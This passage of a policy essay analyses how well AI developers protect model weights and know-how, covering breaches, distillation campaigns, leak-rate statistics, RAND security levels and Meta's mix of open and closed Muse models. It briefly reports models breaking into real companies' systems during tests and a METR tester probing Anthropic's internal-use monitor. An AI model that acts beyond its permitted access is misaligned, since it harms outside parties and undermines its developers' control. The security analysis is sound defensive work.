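Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes what seems to be the same incident. According to the summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of an outside tip.

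The group could only use the model, not copy it, and only until the key stopped working, though headlines called this a leak. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that unauthorised access "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. A file that hundreds of employees can copy is at risk for the same reason. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but this was a guess, and a spy with a stolen key could have used the model but not copied it.

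*Closing the AI Security Gap* finds Anthropic's lapses more worrying than OpenAI's. Anthropic's lapses do suggest carelessness, and its model was far more dangerous than anything OpenAI had in 2023. But the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI may have done more lasting damage, because the company could not take back what the hacker had read.

Closed developers have probably lost more capability through their ordinary products than through any of these breaches. In September 2026 three US agencies named six China-based companies that had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

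| When | Developer | What happened | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker read a staff forum | Know-how |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | A wrong setting exposed details of Mythos Preview | News of an unannounced model |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | It published Claude Code's source code by mistake | Know-how about a product |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Outsiders used Mythos Preview through a contractor | Use of the model |
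| Reported September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI | Six companies distilled their models | Some of the capability |

### Has anyone stolen a closed developer's weights?

At least one small company has had model weights stolen. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime pictures, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories, and copies of its image models soon spread online. NovelAI had made those models by further training Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download. That may be why the *International AI Safety Report* doesn't count the case as a documented theft. There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading closed developer up to December 2026.

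These companies don't claim they could stop every attacker. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, covers criminal gangs, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet keep out the most capable state attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3 of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not a determined state.

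Good defences therefore can't fully explain why no theft is known. Either the most capable states haven't made a serious attempt, or they have succeeded and nobody has told the public.

### Are the two groups comparable?

Closed developers have usually had the best models, so they attract better attackers, which would make them look worse than an open lab with equally good security. But they also spend more on protection. In late 2023, when Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, its security chief Jason Clinton told VentureBeat that protecting the weights took almost half of his time. By 2026 the company's controls included limits on how fast data could leave its network, a ban on running unapproved programs, and a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. A lab that releases its weights has no reason to pay for such controls until it decides to withhold a model. These two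 differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and no one knows which effect is larger.

Developers also differ in how much they disclose. Most of the details about the contractors come from Anthropic's own report, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. If we counted only known incidents, Anthropic would look worse than a company that kept quiet about its own.

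Comparing models within one company is more informative, because the staff, culture and security team stay roughly the same. Meta sent LLaMA to outside researchers and it leaked within a week, whereas Voicebox stayed on Meta's machines and has no known leak. The closed developers fit this pattern. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, and the contractors who reached Mythos Preview had credentials to access it but no copy of the model. These are few cases, but in all of them the outcome depended more on who held copies than on whether the staff expected to publish.

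NovelAI is an exception because its weights were stolen in a break-in. It was a small company that didn't publish by default, so its case suggests that size and money matter more than openness.

### The rule of three

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to judge how much a record with no failures is worth. Call one model kept for one year a model-year, and suppose that each model-year carries the same independent chance p of a leak. The chance of getting through N model-years without one is

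(1 − p)ᴺ

If p is so high that this chance falls below 5%, we can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The highest value we can't reject is the one for which (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is

p ≈ 3/N

Thirty model-years without a leak are therefore compatible with a leak rate of up to 10% a year. At that rate, a lab that withheld a model for three years would have a 27% chance of a leak. The true rate could also be close to zero. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take 300 model-years without a leak.

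| True leak rate per year | Chance of no leak in 15 model-years | In 30 | In 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 74% | 5% |
| 5% | 46% | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 21% | 4% | Practically zero |

The models that open-leaning developers withheld with no known leak, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-Max, add up to roughly 40 model-years by December 2026. The rule of three would then give a limit of about 7.5%. However, more than half of those years belong to five Google models that relied on the same company's defences, and one good break-in might have taken them all. If we count each developer once per year, however many models it was withholding, about 15 years remain and the limit rises to 18%. (The shortcut gives 20%, which is slightly too high when N is this small.)

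Even that figure makes the record look better than it is, because it excludes the models that leaked. Nearly all of them leaked through outsiders who had been given copies, which is a decent reason to exclude them. But anyone who chooses which cases to count after seeing the outcomes can produce a group with no leaks.

The same calculation for closed developers covers about ten developer-years, counting OpenAI since 2020 and Anthropic since it launched Claude in 2023. That record is consistent with a yearly leak rate of up to 26%. Ranges of 0 to 18% for the other group and 0 to 26% for closed developers don't show which group is safer.

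The defences also faced little testing in many of these years. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands. Sella Nevo of RAND told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he wasn't worried about the models of the time, but that models could plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years. If the open-leaning developers had something worth a serious attacker's effort in only half of their 15 years, the limit rises to about 35%.

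The risk of theft may also be growing. In its August report, Anthropic argued that stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers get better at checking customers and blocking distillation, because thieves lose their easier options. If so, a leak rate measured in 2022 would underestimate the risk in 2026, even if security had stayed the same.

### Thefts that nobody reports

All these limits assume that every leak becomes known. If only a fraction d of leaks do, the limit becomes about 3/(dN). For example, if the public hears about one theft in five, 30 model-years with no known theft would be compatible with a theft rate of almost 50% a year.

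The value of d depends on who takes the file. Someone who wants everybody to have a model posts it publicly, so d is close to 1 for leaks like LLaMA's. A spy wants to keep the theft secret, so it becomes public only if the developer notices and discloses it. A clean record is therefore moderate evidence against public leaks and very weak evidence against espionage.

OpenAI's handling of a forum intrusion shows why a developer might not disclose a theft. Its executives told employees about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024 only because people who knew about it talked to reporters. For those fifteen months, anyone judging OpenAI by its public record would have missed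 the incident.

Developers also fail to notice failures on their own systems. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons blocked nothing on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The same error stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. After discovering this, Anthropic said there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

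In a second example, Claude models entered real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three reported cases to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. A letter from Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest case went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic then had to search 481 million transcripts and did not find an incident from January until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

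None of these failures was a theft of weights, which developers watch for much more closely. A multi-terabyte transfer ought to be easier to spot than one bad test among millions. But Anthropic took months to find the incidents even with a full written record of those tests, and a competent thief would try to leave no record. Even Linwei Ding, who was no expert, copied Google's files for eleven months.

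The distillation campaigns are some evidence against a large hidden theft. A company with the weights of a leading Claude or GPT model would have little reason to query that model on an industrial scale, so the six companies probably didn't have them. The campaigns are weaker evidence against theft by governments. An intelligence agency that stole a model for its own hacking operations might never share it with a company, since wider use would make discovery more likely.

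### What the leaks of open models prove

Critics of open labs should be just as cautious about what they infer from the leaks. Nevo objects to drawing lessons from LLaMA and miqu because developers protect files less when they don't value them much, which makes those files easier to leak. The same objection applies to most of the leaks. This difference in protection could produce the whole pattern even if researchers' attitude to publishing had no effect.

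The leaks also don't establish how often restricted models leak. LLaMA became famous because it leaked, while models that stayed with approved researchers, like OPT-175B, attracted little attention. Hugging Face hosts many models under gated access, and nobody seems to have counted how many have leaked. Without that number, three or four well-known cases are consistent with most such models leaking or very few.

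Most open labs have never seriously tried to guard a model on their own machines, so they have no track record, good or bad.

A track record would take decades to build, and a lab can learn more by paying skilled people to attack its defences. Anthropic let a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spend three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors internal use of its models. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. An open lab could similarly hire testers to try to copy the weights of a harmless model, held under the controls it plans to use for a dangerous one.

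## Can a lab change its habits for one model and stay open elsewhere?

Testers can only attack controls that already exist, so an open lab first has to decide what it would do differently for one dangerous model. Five changes matter most.

- **A small named team.** The lab keeps one list of people who can copy the weights and another of people who know the whole training method. Everyone else gets at most permission to use the model.
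- **Need-to-know.** Colleagues can know that the model exists and why the lab is withholding it, but only the team sees how it works in detail.
- **No copies on shared research systems.** The rule has to cover backups, compressed copies, retrained versions and the intermediate versions saved during training, as well as the final file.
- **Publication review for related work.** Someone who knows the method checks papers, code and models from the rest of the lab in case they give it away.
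- **Exit procedures.** When someone leaves the team, the lab removes their permissions the same day, collects their equipment and goes through what they must keep confidential.

Exit interviews take longer at an open lab because the lab has to explain to departing researchers which parts of several years' work are confidential.

Shared research systems now include AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to much of a company's code may reveal restricted information to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The team working on the withheld model therefore needs its own assistant, or the shared assistant must be blocked from reading the team's files.

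Small models need review as much as papers do. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, and releasing the smaller one releases some of the large one's ability. Before releasing a model distilled from a withheld one, the lab has to test whether the dangerous capability transferred.

### RAND's levels and open habits

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five cumulative security levels for know-how, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. They assume that the lab also protects its weights to an appropriate standard, partly because weights can reveal how a developer made a model. They present the levels as estimates of the minimum security needed against each class and don't recommend a particular level.

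| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Controls most at odds with open habits | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Capable professionals | Need-to-know sharing; lists of authorised people; structured offboarding | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
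| 4 | Most state-backed operations | Review of publications and social media; strict rules on foreign travel; remote work only from approved places | Changes how the organisation operates |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | No remote work on the protected methods; nobody in more than one top compartment; possibly living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience, without exceptions |

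An open lab could probably adopt most of level 2 for one model within weeks, and few researchers outside the team would notice. The level also includes protected channels for whistleblowers, which give a researcher who objects to the lab's conduct an alternative to a journalist or a public website.

But RAND counts insiders in the third class of attacker, so a lab needs level 3 to stop an employee who believes everyone should have the model. At this level, software monitors each employee and flags anything unusual for that person. Security staff make spot checks, and the lab bans removable drives and restricts screenshots and copying text. Researchers who are used to moving code between a laptop, a university server and GitHub would run into these rules every day.

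Large uploads are routine at an open lab, so monitoring works better if the team keeps the withheld model on machines it doesn't use for open research. Any transfer from those machines to the outside would then be suspicious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company can reach level 3, since defence contractors and firms in other regulated industries already work in much this way.

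The conflict becomes severe at Level 4. A researcher who needs permission to travel abroad, must report some personal relationships and can't post about work without a review has lost much of what made an open lab attractive. The level also bans AI coding assistants that run on someone else's servers, a serious handicap for programmers who depend on them. Another measure is the canary trap, in which the lab plants false information to trace a leak. Scientists have to trust one another's results, so false documents could do real harm even inside a small team.

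The levels introduce publication review too late for an open lab. They put it at level 4, after many other controls, which makes sense for a company that keeps its methods secret by default and wants to catch the occasional careless remark. At a publish-by-default lab, papers and code are the most obvious way for a method to get out, and a rival can read them without spying. Such a lab needs publication review from the start, even if it never adopts the travel rules. It can limit the review to work that bears on the withheld model.

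The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about security levels 1 and 2, and about the importance of dividing know-how into compartments. They disagreed sharply about measures that would reduce productivity, hurt collaboration or change an organisation's culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth those drawbacks in a particular organisation. They were similarly split over physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Experts from the intelligence world mostly thought these essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

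Neither side was arguing about a lab that restricts a single model, and the lost output depends heavily on how many researchers are restricted. Suppose a lab of 600 researchers puts 30 under level 4 rules, and each of them gets 30% less done. The lab loses 1.5% of its output, compared with 30% if the same rules applied to everyone. The real loss would be larger, because the 30 probably include some of the best researchers and their colleagues can no longer consult them freely, but it would still be far less than if the whole lab were restricted.

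A lab worried mainly about small groups misusing the weights could protect the know-how at level 2 or 3 and add publication review. Protecting it at level 4 makes sense only if the lab wants to stop a state from rebuilding the model.

### Meta as a live case

Meta has run open and closed work side by side since 2025, though protection against theft doesn't seem to have been the main reason. That summer it formed Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, former chief executive of the data company Scale AI. In August it reorganised again, according to *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025). A small group called TBD Lab would train the largest models, while FAIR remained a separate research lab and was supposed to supply ideas for them. TBD Lab reportedly worked in its own area near Mark Zuckerberg's office. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its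 AI teams, including FAIR, but none from TBD Lab.

In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI was necessary for a good future, but he also said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe (Fortune, 2025). Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new organisation, came out in April 2026 without its weights. Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Meta had a commercial motive, because it wanted proprietary models that it could charge people to use.

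Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August with closed weights and no mention of opening them, then partly reversed course five days later. It released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, for anyone to download and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, thought the change came so quickly that it looked like a response to something rather than a planned strategy, and noted that promising "a version" left Meta room to hold something back.

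| Date in 2026 | Model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch; Meta released an open version on 15 October |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open from the start |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch; Meta would not say whether it would open them |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed; customers use it through Meta's own services |

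Meta kept its promise after about ten weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the open version had extra safety training and met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework. Three days earlier, the company had launched the more capable Muse Wonder only through its API and coding tool. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported the silence about Muse Spark 1.3. By October, Meta was opening an older model while keeping its best one closed, much as Mistral and Alibaba do.

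Meta also gave its independent directors authority to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether the company follows them. The newsletter Sources describes a new board committee with the power to audit releases. This could reassure staff who suspect that "too dangerous" really means "too valuable", because a committee of outsiders is more believable than an executive with a sales target. Patience thinks the test will come when Meta considers releasing a truly frontier-class model. Muse Spark Open was a weak test, since Meta had already promised to release it and had a stronger model.

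The committee can judge whether Meta should release a model, but its announced powers don't include checking whether an employee could copy a model the company withholds.

### What is known about security around the Muse models

Outsiders don't know how many people can copy Muse Wonder's weights, whether FAIR's researchers are among them, or whether TBD Lab has separate computer systems as well as a separate space. No leak of a closed Muse model seems to have been reported. But Muse Wonder was less than two months old in early December, and anyone tempted to steal Muse Spark 1.2 after 10 August could have waited for the official release.

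Two details suggest that Meta's open and closed work are not fully separate. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits the model to "the work of teams across Meta", so at least part of the know-how probably extends well beyond one small lab. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer by distilling the closed Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and a licence with almost no restrictions, so rivals can legally use it to help train their own models. Patience points out that this gives them some of what Meta paid for when it trained Muse Spark. Meta did this deliberately and probably judged the model harmless. Distilling a dangerous model for open release would need the kind of test described above.

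Meta also had an embarrassing containment failure that summer, when one of its models broke into another company's systems during a test. Zuckerberg published a long essay on openness days later, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Nobody is known to have taken the model's weights, but a company that loses control of what a model does in a test can't be assumed to have complete control of the test machines, which may also hold the weights.

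The open release also weakens the common reassurance that a stolen frontier model is useless without a data centre. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up 816 gigabytes, which just fits in their combined memory. If somebody posted a withheld model of similar design, a small group or a well-paid hobbyist could run it. Muse Wonder is probably harder to run, since Meta built it on a larger base model.

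### Can controls wait until a model proves dangerous?

Meta promised an open model five days after launching a closed one. Moving from open to closed is much harder for a lab, because by the time a safety test finds a dangerous capability, people have already been working with the model for weeks or months.

Training creates many copies of a model because developers regularly save its state so that they can restart after a fault. A 90-day run that saves twice a day produces 180 files unless someone deletes the old ones, and the later files are almost as capable as the final model. Researchers take some to test fine-tuning methods or track down a bug, and evaluation teams make compressed versions that need less computing power. Each copy has its own permissions, and finding every copy afterwards is difficult even for a closed company, as OpenAI discovered with its escaped prototype.

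An open release puts copies of the weights outside the company before the decision to release is final. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, seven companies were already offering hosted access to it, four platforms had the weights ready to download, and the model had been adapted to chips from four manufacturers. Some of these companies almost certainly received the weights in advance to prepare. If a late test had found something alarming, Meta would have had to ask all of them to delete their copies and trust that they had. A lab that might withhold a model should therefore give partners nothing until it has finished the last safety test, even if this delays support for some chips by a few weeks.

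In his essay, Zuckerberg proposed that frontier labs share intermediate training versions and technical staff with the US government, as an alternative to fixed periods of review before release. This would help officials learn about dangers earlier, but sending them the files would give another organisation a copy of the weights before anyone knew how dangerous the finished model would be. Government experts could avoid this by testing the intermediate versions on the developer's machines.

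Know-how is even harder to restrict after the fact. If a lab decides in June to keep a training method secret, staff who discussed it at an all-hands meeting in March will still know it, and so will rivals who have read a paper about it.

Some controls also take a long time to set up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any organisation that may need level 3 or higher within several years to start preparing its buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks early. At level 4, the slow items include shielded rooms and a system for assessing whether employees pose a risk. Secure facilities for level 5 can take years to build and accredit. If training takes three or four months, a lab that orders any of these after a bad test result will get them long after it needed them.

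On the other hand, a lab can't run every project as though it were building a weapon. Suppose one in ten of its large models turns out to need withholding. Controls that start before training will then apply to nine harmless models for every dangerous one. That is acceptable for cheap measures and absurd for expensive ones, so it makes sense to introduce them in stages:

| Stage | What the lab does | Why it can't wait, or can |
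|---|---|---|
| Before training | Keeps all weights on restricted servers; names who can copy them; records every copy | Nobody can reliably find unrecorded copies later |
| During training | Delays papers on the new methods; sends no weights to partners | A publication or a partner's copy is practically irreversible |
| After a worrying test | Cuts the list of people with access; deletes spare copies; starts close monitoring | The records from earlier stages make this quick, if the monitoring software is already installed |
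| If the lab withholds the model | Restricts know-how further and reviews related work for as long as necessary | Only now does the lab know which work is related |

The lab needs a trigger for the first stage. The amount of computing planned for the run is an easy one, because the lab knows it in advance, but efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less. A second trigger could be how close the previous model came to a danger threshold. Both will miss a model that becomes dangerous only after fine-tuning, or when somebody connects it to new tools. If the lab has already released the weights by then, it has no remedy.

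The staged approach delays an open lab's papers about its largest models by a few months. For most labs that is a modest sacrifice. It would be a larger one for projects that share logs and intermediate versions during training, because outsiders may have a nearly finished model before anyone has tested the final one, so such projects can't credibly promise to withhold it.

### Would the separation last?

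Defenders of separation can point out that the restrictions apply to one model rather than the whole organisation. A set of weights is easy to define, a few dozen people can do the work that requires copying it, and most of RAND's controls up to level 3 can apply to one compartment. The other researchers keep publishing, so they have much less reason to resent the exception. This is the old advice to protect narrow areas strongly. Meta's October releases add a little support, since a company with thousands of AI staff opened one large model and kept a better one closed in the same week.

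Critics can reply that a lab can clearly mark off a model's file but not the know-how behind it. Modern models combine advances in data, training and hardware, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. They raise this as a difficulty for level 5, but it also affects a small team at lower levels. If the team takes ideas from open researchers and shares none in return, those researchers will eventually notice which of their papers the lab has come to see as sensitive.

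A researcher outside the team may independently discover a training technique used for the withheld model and write a paper about it. If the reviewer approves the paper, the technique becomes public. If the reviewer blocks it and explains why, one more person knows the secret. If the reviewer blocks it without explanation, a researcher who joined the lab to publish has good reason to be angry. A good open lab will face this often, because its researchers work on the same problems with the same tools. The least bad option may be to bring the researcher into the team and record the discovery for later credit.

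Review also tends to expand. A reviewer will get blamed for approving a paper that helps a rival, but nobody notices when the reviewer holds back a harmless one, so reviewers can come to treat any paper about large models as "related to the withheld model."

Meta's open research lab, FAIR, lost ground while its closed one, TBD Lab, grew. FAIR went through job cuts and a dispute over publication review, and TBD Lab had the largest training runs. But this is poor evidence that guarding a dangerous model destroys an open culture, because Meta was trying to catch up with competitors and satisfy investors. It would probably have moved people and computing power to its flagship models even without concerns about theft. The warning for other labs is that a separate team attracts money and talent when its model is also the most valuable one. Ambitious researchers will want to join that team, and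 those outside it will have less to publish that interests other people.

Leaders' public arguments also affect whether employees accept an exception. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that safety rests on a balance of power and calls the idea that only extreme concentration can make AI safe "inherently problematic". An employee who agreed with him would find it hard to accept, a year later, that Meta alone should hold its most powerful model. An open lab that expects to make exceptions would do better to argue for them in the same essay that makes its case for openness.

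Separation therefore looks workable for the weights but much less secure for the method. A lab can improve its chances by putting the scope of the review in writing and giving each restriction an end date, after which the paper is published unless someone outside the team agrees to extend the delay. Authors would then know that their work was only delayed, as the physicists did when they sent their fission papers to a journal in 1940. An end date suits a training trick that rivals will soon discover anyway, but if a model can help someone build a weapon, the lab would have to guard its weights until the capability no longer gave anyone an advantage.
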